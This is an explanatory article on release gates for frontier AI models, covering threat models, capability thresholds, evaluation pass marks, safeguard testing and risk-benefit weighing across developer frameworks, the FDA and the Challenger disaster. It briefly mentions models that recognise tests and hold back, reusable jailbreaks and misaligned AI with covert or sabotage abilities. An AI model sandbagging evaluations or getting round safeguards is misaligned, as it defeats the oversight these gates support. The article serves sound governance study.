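# Threat models and risk-benefit assessments as release gates for AI systems

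## What is a release gate, and what is decided at it?

A release gate is a point in an AI system's development that the system may not pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body has approved. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, put gates before a public release and sometimes before earlier steps, such as further training. The people who decide can draw on a threat model, which is an account of how the system could cause harm, and a risk-benefit assessment, which is a judgement on whether the benefits of releasing it justify the remaining risk.

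OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first policy on severe risks, illustrates the decision with an invented case. Engineers train a model, and tests rate the risk from its ability to persuade people as "high", the third of four levels. OpenAI does not allow the release of any model rated above "medium". A specialist team draws up safeguards, an internal advisory group agrees to the plan, and the group's chair passes the case to the company's leadership, who decide. The board of directors receives the papers and could reverse the decision, but does not. Later tests rate the risk as "medium" with the safeguards in place, an outside auditor confirms the result, and the company clears the model for release. Everyone in this case agrees about the score, and nobody presses for an early release. If they disagreed, the outcome would depend on who has the power to decide.

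### The working terms

A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with a system, by what steps, and what would prevent it. The term comes from computer security. For example, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for Microsoft engineers, describes an eavesdropper who replays a customer's exchange with a bank's server, such as a debit from an account. The attack works if the server does not check the sequence of messages, and adding that check prevents it.

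For frontier AI, the paths to harm are longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three paths recur most often: a model helps someone develop a biological weapon, helps someone automate or improve cyberattacks, or speeds up AI research by doing the work of human experts.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 threshold for "high" risk from weapons included a model that would enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a biological or chemical threat. Safeguards reduce the risk in several ways: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting misuse, limiting who has access, and protecting the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training,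 and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI planned to measure it by running the same tests on a version of a model with safeguards and a version without them. Testers could tune the version without safeguards for a particular kind of misuse. The release rule depended only on the score of the version with safeguards, not on how much good the model would do, so OpenAI's gate was based on a threat model but included no risk-benefit assessment.

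A veto is the power to stop a release that others want, without needing their agreement.

### Where the parts come from

Microsoft built threat modelling into its release process over several years. Kohnfelder and Garg wanted every product team to check its designs for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as another user), tampering with data, repudiability (breaking the rules without leaving a trace), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers meant for administrators). Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* still uses this list, known by its initials as STRIDE. In January 2002 Bill Gates announced a trustworthy computing initiative in an email to all employees. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) course text, the Security Development Lifecycle was one of the initiative's early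 results.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a process in which Microsoft's product teams modelled threats to each component during design, then tested most heavily where the models showed risk. Before release, a central team from outside the product group carried out a Final Security Review. Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most important part of the process, though Lipner and Howard added that it would achieve nothing if no one acted on the models. Their evidence for the process as a whole was a drop in security bulletins for a handful of products, which they considered too little for firm conclusions.

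STRIDE covers damage to the product's own resources, such as files and settings. Many frontier threat models instead cover harm to others from a product that works as designed. A developer cannot simply patch this kind of problem, because the dangerous ability is often also useful.

Medicine has a longer record with products of that kind. All drugs can have adverse effects, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. According to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), reviewers consider how severe the disease is, what other treatments exist, how uncertain the evidence is and what measures could manage the risk. They judge for the intended patients as a whole, and may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly accept. For opioids and other controlled drugs, they also consider misuse by people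 other than the patients, which is the nearest parallel to the misuse of an AI model. A 2012 law requires the agency to use a structured framework when it weighs benefits and risks.

The sequence of sign-offs comes from safety engineering. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how NASA cleared a shuttle for flight. Contractors certified in writing that their components were ready. NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates and sent certificates of their own to the programme manager. About two weeks before launch, a conference under the Associate Administrator for Space Flight completed the review. From 48 hours before launch, a management team was on call for new problems.

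### Blocking and advisory reviews

A release review can be blocking, meaning the system cannot be released unless it passes, or advisory, meaning the review informs someone who may release the system anyway. A review's name doesn't show which kind it is, since a "safety board" can be either, and a company can require a review without requiring that the system pass it. The two can be told apart by asking whether the release needs approval, who gives it, whether anyone can overrule that person, and what happens if the evidence is missing.

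At first, it was ambiguous whether Microsoft's Final Security Review was a release gate. Software had to go through it, but Lipner and Howard called it "not simply a pass/fail exercise"; it gave top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack. Microsoft's later guidance on the review, *Phase 5*, requires a security advisor to certify the software before it ships, and lets the advisor grant exceptions where the overall risk is tolerable. If the advisor and the product team cannot agree, the software stays unreleased until the team either fixes the problem or takes a written case to senior executives, who can overrule the advisor. A team that fails to document the required information fails the review immediately.

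OpenAI's 2023 framework combined a blocking rule with an advisory body. The Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the decision and could do so without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". The board could reverse the decision. So in practice, the limit at "medium" would stop a release only if the leadership or the board accepted that the model exceeded it. The group is still advisory in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, under which leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. OpenAI's statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit describes a blocking review, at least on paper, in which a joint board with Microsoft had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold.

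Advice can influence a decision even when it isn't binding. The FDA convenes committees of outside experts whose votes it doesn't have to follow. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) tracked the agency's decisions after 409 committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021. By November 2022 the agency had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs with a favourable vote (97%) and 20 of the 60 with an unfavourable vote. Time explains part of those 20 approvals, since the agency was still holding back 88% of the drugs one year after an unfavourable vote, and new evidence may have come in later. But it seldom reconvened a committee to review that evidence.

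The agreement is hard to interpret because the experts may simply have predicted what the agency would do. A body that only advises may also have no say over whether anyone consults it. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs going to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

The treatment of missing evidence was central to the loss of the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the boosters' rubber seals had flown. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the engineers could not quantify the danger because they had no flight data for such cold.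 Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," the company's vice-president of engineering told the Commission. The contractor normally had to show that the rocket was ready, but that night, without any formal change to the procedure, the lack of evidence counted in favour of launching.

The Commission also found that a NASA project manager had placed a formal constraint on further launches after an earlier flight came back with damaged seals, then waived it six times in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. A restriction has little effect if one person can lift it without others knowing.

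### The decisions a gate can cover

"Release" covers several steps, and they differ most in how far a developer can go back on them.

| Decision | What changes | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing training | The model may gain new abilities | Yes, by stopping or returning to an earlier version |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems use the model | Yes, but not the effects of what the model has already done |
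| Limited access | Selected outsiders use it | Yes, by closing their access |
| General release | The public uses it through the developer's servers | Yes, at a cost to customers |
| Release of weights | Anyone can download, run and alter a copy | No |
| New use of an existing model | The same model gets new users, tools or tasks | Usually, by withdrawing that use |

A model can pass at one of these points and fail at another. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed deployment up to "medium" residual risk and allowed further development up to "high", so engineers could keep working on a model at "high" but could not deploy it. In a second invented case, staff forecast that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, and the company must pause training until it has safeguards that bring the risk back to "high". Not every developer has both kinds of gate. Of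 the twelve published policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development.

Limiting access is both a release decision and a safeguard. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might itself reduce the risk enough to permit deployment. Releasing the weights, by contrast, removes safeguards, because monitoring for misuse and closing accounts work only while the developer runs the servers. An accurate estimate of residual risk for downloadable weights therefore has to exclude those safeguards.

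Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, often begins before any public release, so a gate at public launch comes too late for it. Early definitions did not clearly cover this use. OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact" and development as work to enhance the technology, and staff who use a finished model for their daily tasks are doing neither. OpenAI did, however, promise tighter security against theft for any model rated "high" before safeguards were applied.

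A new use can need its own decision even if the model stays the same. In drug regulation, a company needs a further approval to market an approved drug for another condition. FDA committees voted on 59 such requests in the period that Daval and colleagues studied, and opposed 21 of them.

### The first frontier frameworks and NIST's go/no-go step

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to develop or release a model. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the idea in 2023 as a "responsible scaling policy". According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy was meant to keep protective measures ahead of a model's dangerous capabilities. A good policy would specify which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe, what protections are in place, how the developer will catch early warnings,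 and what it will do if capabilities exceed what the protections can handle, including being ready to pause.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's central commitment, which is to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy's safety levels resemble the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, but Anthropic expected to revise its own far more often. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December. Both policies were voluntary, and OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative".

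A more general version of the gate already existed in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for organisations that build or use AI of any kind. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* gives the release date as 26 January 2023. At the step numbered MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment "should proceed". NIST's *Manage* advises formally weighing the system's risks against its benefits, and it allows for the conclusion that AI is the wrong tool for the task. In a related step, the organisation documents the residual risk, which NIST defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks, for the people who will buy or use the system.

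NIST, which is now revising the framework, thus included a weighing of benefits, which OpenAI's rule lacked. But MANAGE 1.1 does not specify who makes the determination, what level of risk rules out deployment, or what happens if evidence is missing. An organisation could comply by holding a review that can block deployment, or by sending a memo to an executive who has already chosen the launch date.

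## How does a threat model become a test that can stop a release?

NIST's go/no-go step leaves each organisation to decide how much risk should rule out a deployment. Frontier developers approach this by working backwards from a harm. They write out how it could happen, look for the step that an AI model would make easier, and test each new model on that step. If a model does well enough to be dangerous, the developer has to show that its safeguards work before releasing it.

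A cyberattack on a well-defended company is a good example. Meta's policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers this case in more detail than the policies of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and it includes pass marks.

### From a harm to a threshold

Meta starts with the outcome, an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss and that AI has made much cheaper or easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers much smaller disasters, in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

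Developers set conditions for which outcomes they address. Meta includes an outcome only if there is a plausible path to it, the damage would be devastating and either immediate or irreparable, and nobody could cause it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. OpenAI applies almost the same conditions to the categories in its Preparedness Framework, and adds that the danger must be measurable.

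The pathway comes next. In Meta's scenario, the victim has the security practices typical of a company of its kind. An intruder gets into the network, gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, finds the valuable data and copies it out, perhaps to demand a ransom. The defenders have a chance to notice the intruder at every stage.

Skilled criminals can already carry out these attacks, so the developer has to ask what makes them difficult. A model adds little risk if it speeds up a stage that was never difficult. It adds much more if it replaces something scarce, such as an experienced intruder's ability to adapt to an unfamiliar network. Meta lists several such abilities, including running a whole intrusion undetected and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could. The capability threshold should be the point where the model removes whatever was limiting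 the attackers.

### How the frameworks word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the 2023 policy's "low" and "medium" ratings because it found they had no operational role. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Meta rates models as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical" by how much they could contribute to a threat scenario. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds and the protections Anthropic plans for each.

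| Framework | Threshold nearest to an attack on a well-defended company | What the developer requires at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Safeguards before release, and tighter security during development |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2: similar to High, but framed as help to small organisations | Acceptable residual risk before release |
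| Google | Cyber uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | A safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and internal approval before external release |
| Meta | High: could substantially contribute to the attack | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" before release |
| Anthropic | None in the table | No cyber-specific protections in the table |

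OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google's cyber level also depends on how much extra harm would result. A test can measure an ability fairly directly, but applying Google's definition also requires estimating how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Google's April 2026 version added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe, though none of them covers cyberattacks.

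Tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's newer document closely follow the wording of High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. Yet the financial damage in the newer document's definition of harm is at least a hundred times smaller. If the harm determined the threshold, the newer thresholds should be lower. OpenAI probably chose abilities that its experts found worrying and kept them when the legal definition changed. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

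OpenAI's cyber scale may also be too short. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes in its comparison of policies, asks developers to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's scale ends at Tier 3, which repeats the Critical definition. A model meets that definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack given only a high-level goal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's model Astra meets it.

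Meta has made its threshold stricter. In the earlier version that METR quotes, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and a developer could nearly always argue that some other tool would have worked. Now a model gets a high rating if it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on written arguments for safety, and concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good one. This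 makes it harder for an outsider to check whether a model has crossed a threshold than if the threshold were a score of 75%.

All these thresholds compare the model's help with a baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is a world with only the best models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because if a developer compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single release crossing the threshold.

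### Choosing the tests and the pass mark

Meta tests for cyber risk in two stages. It starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each has a single target and minimal defences, and counts as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that its risk is moderate or lower and requires no further cyber tests for that deployment. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not go ahead with the deployment until harder tests are complete.

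A model can reach that pass mark even if it fails most of its attempts. Suppose it has a 13% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving a given challenge at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Such a model can therefore trigger the harder tests, which is sensible for a stage meant to catch anything suspicious.

The harder tests use a network like the example company's, with several machines and standard defences. The model has to get in, gain privileges, move across the network and reach its objective. For example, Meta says that one complete success within ten attempts, without setting off any alerts, would confirm the high rating.

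OpenAI also begins with automated evaluations, which it runs on every model the framework covers. It sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks on the model by experts, tests by outside evaluators or laboratory studies. The group judges all the evidence together, so a high score can prompt an investigation but doesn't decide its result.

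### Why it is easier to rule danger out

An easy test is most informative when the model fails it. A model that cannot break into one poorly defended machine is very unlikely to take over a guarded corporate network. Success on the easy test is much weaker evidence that the model could take over the network, because the real attack is longer and the defenders can respond. Meta accordingly describes its test suite as designed to "validate the absence of risk". OpenAI likewise says that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

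To establish the danger, a developer would need evidence that the model makes real attackers more successful against real companies. Nobody can responsibly run an experiment to get that evidence. Simulated networks are more realistic than puzzles, but they still leave out much of what makes an attack succeed or fail, such as a security team that gets suspicious and shuts off a server.

But a model may also fail a test of something it can do, because the testers used the wrong prompts or gave it too little time or poor tools. Developers therefore work on elicitation, the attempt to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI tests at the most capable settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). If it plans to release the weights, it should also test what further training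 could add. Meta gives its models generous budgets and reads the transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix. A model that recognises a test and holds back would defeat some of these efforts.

Even after all this, OpenAI treats the measured ability as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. The main difficulty in ruling out danger is that a test shows the least a model can do, while the people deciding on its release need to know the most it could do. Developers use a safety margin to cover the difference.

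Google builds its margin into "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the threshold. That may be reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but an outsider would want to see the reasons.

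OpenAI has applied its margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence of a crossing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The company paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Under OpenAI's rule, missing evidence counts against going ahead, whereas it counted in favour on the night before the Challenger launch.

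The rule gets harder to follow as models improve. Once every new model passes the easy tests, those tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. The developer must then either run slow, realistic tests or assume that each model is over the threshold and rely on its safeguards.

### A laboratory trial of one step

A rare direct test of one step in a threat model comes from biology. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. But making a weapon also requires practical laboratory work, and it was unclear whether good written answers would help a beginner do it.

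In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. Independent assessors judged the results, and the team registered its statistical plan before learning which participants had AI help. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many participants completed a core set of tasks.

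This is good evidence that written test scores can overstate how much a model helps in practice. It supports OpenAI's caution about treating a pass as proof of danger, and it counts against the idea that mid-2025 models had turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

The trial's result is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. Suppose the 153 people had split evenly and half of each group had succeeded at some task. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 16 percentage points, so the trial would usually have missed a true gain of ten points. A gain of that size could matter a great deal if many people were trying. To rule out an important effect, researchers have to decide in advance how large an effect would be important and then run a trial large enough to exclude it.

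The result is also specific to the models and users studied. The novices were study volunteers, while someone planning an attack might persist for months or find skilled partners. The models are now more than a year old, and today's are far more capable. Trials with people take time, so a developer that releases new models every few months will often have laboratory evidence only about an earlier one. For a release gate, such trials are most useful for checking whether the quicker tests measure the right thing.

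### Testing the safeguards

When a model is over the threshold, the next question is whether an attacker could get the dangerous help despite the safeguards. OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen in the planned release, matches safeguards to each, and chooses a measure and a pass mark for every safeguard. For the company network, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses to help with intrusions, that monitoring catches people who get around the refusals, or that only vetted users can reach the strongest version. Each argument needs its own evidence. Refusals also hinder a company's own security staff, who need the same skills to find flaws before criminals do, so Meta plans to make some of these abilities available to trusted customers.

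Meta gives example targets for one kind of safeguard in biology. On a set of questions that could support biological weapons work, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% when testers use a typical collection of attacks on the safeguards. A model could meet the second target and still give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests under attack. Meta may raise the targets for more capable models, and it also wants evidence that the safeguards work against realistic attackers. Even so, 40% is a low target for a safeguard that is supposed to reduce a high-risk model's risk to "moderate or lower".

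A model can pass hundreds of tests and still fail about 1% of the time. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model's help with an intrusion, and all of them fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no success.

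At a rate of 1%, 1,000 similar attempts after release would produce about 10 successes. The true rate could be far lower, but testers cannot establish that from 300 attempts. They would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. A single success in 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that real attackers behave like the testers. Real attackers learn from each refusal and drop the approaches that fail. Someone who finds a working jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards) can reuse and share it, after which most attempts may succeed. The testers' 300 attempts may not be independent either. If they are all variations on one idea, they reveal little about the other ideas an attacker might try.

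One remedy is to test with stronger attacks. Anthropic used to rely heavily on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to develop an internal method that would find at least as much as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026 on its safeguards against biological weapons, and declared the goal met in October. A clean result is more reassuring when the attack is stronger, but it still gives no probability for jailbreaks that neither the system nor the participants thought of.

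### Stating what remains

The last step is to estimate the residual risk. For the attack on the company, a simple estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the share that get past the model's safeguards and by the share of those that succeed against the company's defences. If 10 out of 1,000 attempts get the model's help and the defences stop nine of those 10, one attack succeeds. This estimate is accurate only if the two barriers are unrelated. People who are good at getting round a model's safeguards are probably also better than average at breaking into companies, so the real figure would be higher.

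Developers mostly state the result in words. Google looks for an "acceptable" level of residual risk, given how widely it will release the model and what other companies' models already offer, and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI wants the risk "sufficiently" minimised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misaligned AI into numbered claims, for example that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and lists what could make them wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Another numbered claim, that the threat modelling itself is sufficient, is perhaps the hardest to support, because no test can cover a pathway nobody has thought of. Meta acknowledges the same problem with its own scenarios.

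Words such as "low" and "acceptable" leave a lot to the discretion of whoever makes the decision, especially if that person is also weighing the model's benefits. These judgments are easier to challenge when the developer publishes the steps behind them, because readers can dispute a particular step, such as the conclusion that 300 failed attempts were enough.

### Threats that resist testing before release

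Developers cannot turn every threat model into a public test. OpenAI, for example, thinks nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risk outside a classified setting, because much of the relevant information is secret. It still makes its models refuse high-risk requests about weapons, but it cannot publicly test how close a model comes to providing real help.

Faster AI research is difficult for a different reason, because much of the effect depends on how a developer uses its models and shows up in the company's own rate of progress. Google may therefore use information about its internal progress alongside tests of the model. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a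 company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before and concludes that the model itself has not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be correct. But if the threshold describes a company's progress, a gate that tests one model at a time may not detect that the company has crossed it.

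Manipulation may be the hardest case. OpenAI's 2023 policy listed persuasion as a risk and used it in its invented case. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework again recognises manipulation as a risk, in the form of influence operations and election interference, but defines no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to manage much of the risk by monitoring after release.

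That choice is reasonable because much of what an influence campaign depends on doesn't exist before release. Testers can measure whether a model's message changes a volunteer's mind, but not how many accounts will spread the message, who will see it or what else those people will hear over the following weeks. Google has nevertheless set a critical level for manipulation, which a model would reach if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to the point of causing severe harm. Google describes this level as exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

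For now, OpenAI expects to detect manipulation mainly after people have started using a model. It can close the accounts behind a campaign that it finds through monitoring, but some of the audience will already have seen the messages.

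## How are benefits weighed against risks, and can the weighing stop a release?

After estimating a model's residual risk, a developer has to decide whether to accept it. A ceiling blocks the release if the risk exceeds a fixed level, however useful the model would be. Under balancing, the developer accepts the risk if the benefits justify it. OpenAI mainly uses a ceiling, while Anthropic has relied on balancing since February 2026.

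### Ceilings and balancing

Suppose a model would bring $20bn of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage, or $10bn, so a developer that weighs benefits against expected loss would release the model. A developer that caps the probability of disaster at 0.5% would not, even if the benefits were ten times as large. If another model had $2bn of benefits and a 0.4% chance of the same disaster, its expected loss would be $4bn. The first developer would withhold that model, but it would pass the second developer's cap.

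A risk ceiling is harder to evade than a weighing of risks against benefits, because a company gains nothing by exaggerating the benefits. It also protects people who bear the risk and get none of the benefit. But it ignores the harm that delaying a release can cause, for example to patients if the model would speed up drug research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to setting a limit on risk that benefits cannot change. OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group judges this from the model's capabilities, the threat model, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The model's benefits are not on that list, although "sufficiently" is vague enough that they could still affect the decision. The group also tries to make its demands as "non-disruptive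 as possible", so it considers the effect on OpenAI's business. Because the group takes other companies' models into account, the limit can change when a rival releases a dangerous model.

Anthropic's policy requires each of its Risk Reports to explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The policy also includes limits on risk, but as recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and does not commit to following all of its recommendations if other developers do not.

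Meta sets a ceiling on risk by requiring it to be "moderate or lower." Google's test of "acceptable" risk is only partly a ceiling, because Google also considers rivals' models.

### How Anthropic argued its case in 2026

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic judged the risks low for each of its main threat models, then described the good it could do at the frontier of AI. It could steer AI towards especially useful work, for example in the life sciences, and make safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy. Because it builds some of the most capable models, it would also have more credibility when advising governments. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep it in a position to do these things.

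The report includes a few figures, such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used Anthropic's research connectors in the previous 28 days. But Anthropic did not estimate the total benefit or express it in a unit comparable with the risks. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists more such counts, including over 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude. To value these discoveries, Anthropic would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have found first, and how many a rival's model would have caught anyway.

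The benefits mattered little in the February determination. Modest benefits are enough to outweigh low risks, and Anthropic expected the benefits to become "more load-bearing" in the argument if risks rose. The determination also covered what the company had already done, so a negative answer would have come after the models were in use.

Using this argument at a release gate is also a problem because the benefits come from being a frontier company, and Anthropic would rarely lose that position by holding back one model for a few months. If every release gets credit for all of these benefits, almost any release will pass. Reviewers need to know what releasing this model now would add compared with releasing it later.

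Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, and is not fixed like the odds in a dice roll. The choice is therefore about how to build AI as well as whether to. This means a model can pass a cost-benefit test even when delaying its release would be better. Suppose a model has $3bn of benefits and $2bn of expected losses, a net gain of $1bn. If a month's delay would cost $0.2bn in benefits and halve the expected losses, waiting would raise the net gain to $1.8bn.

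By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The filters were still not running on this traffic when Anthropic made its February determination.

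Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI. He lists the benefits the company named, which include its safeguards, its support for some safety laws, its refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its decision to delay wider access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Several of these are acts of restraint. They are good reasons to prefer Anthropic to a less careful company in the same position, but weaker reasons to think society gains from another release.

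The same answer could have been right both times if the margin was large. But in February Anthropic did not say what level of risk would have reversed its determination, so readers cannot tell how close the decision was. Judging by its reasoning, the answer might have changed if it had found that one of the main threats was serious, or if there had been evidence that speeding up the industry does more harm than good.

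On the second point, Anthropic was unsure even whether the effect was good or bad. Its commercial success attracts investment to AI, and other developers may build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Faster progress also leaves less time to study the models and regulate them. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring advanced AI before there is enough hardware to speed up progress further. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that risks were low. They may well be larger than any of the benefits it listed.

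Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits but objects that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this". Outside review could help, although so far it has concentrated on the risks. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's terms for a full external review cover the report's reasoning, its key claims and ways to reduce risk, but not specifically whether the benefits are real.

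### The comparison with medicines

In the FDA's structured framework for medicines, reviewers fill in a table with four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the benefits, and the risks with ways to manage them. For each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions, then explain their overall judgement. They don't need to convert everything into one number. A reader who disagrees can see whether they dispute the evidence or the weight given to it.

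| | FDA review of a new drug | Anthropic's determination of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision covers | One drug for a stated group of patients | The company's development and deployment so far |
| Evidence of benefit | Usually controlled trials | Examples and usage figures |
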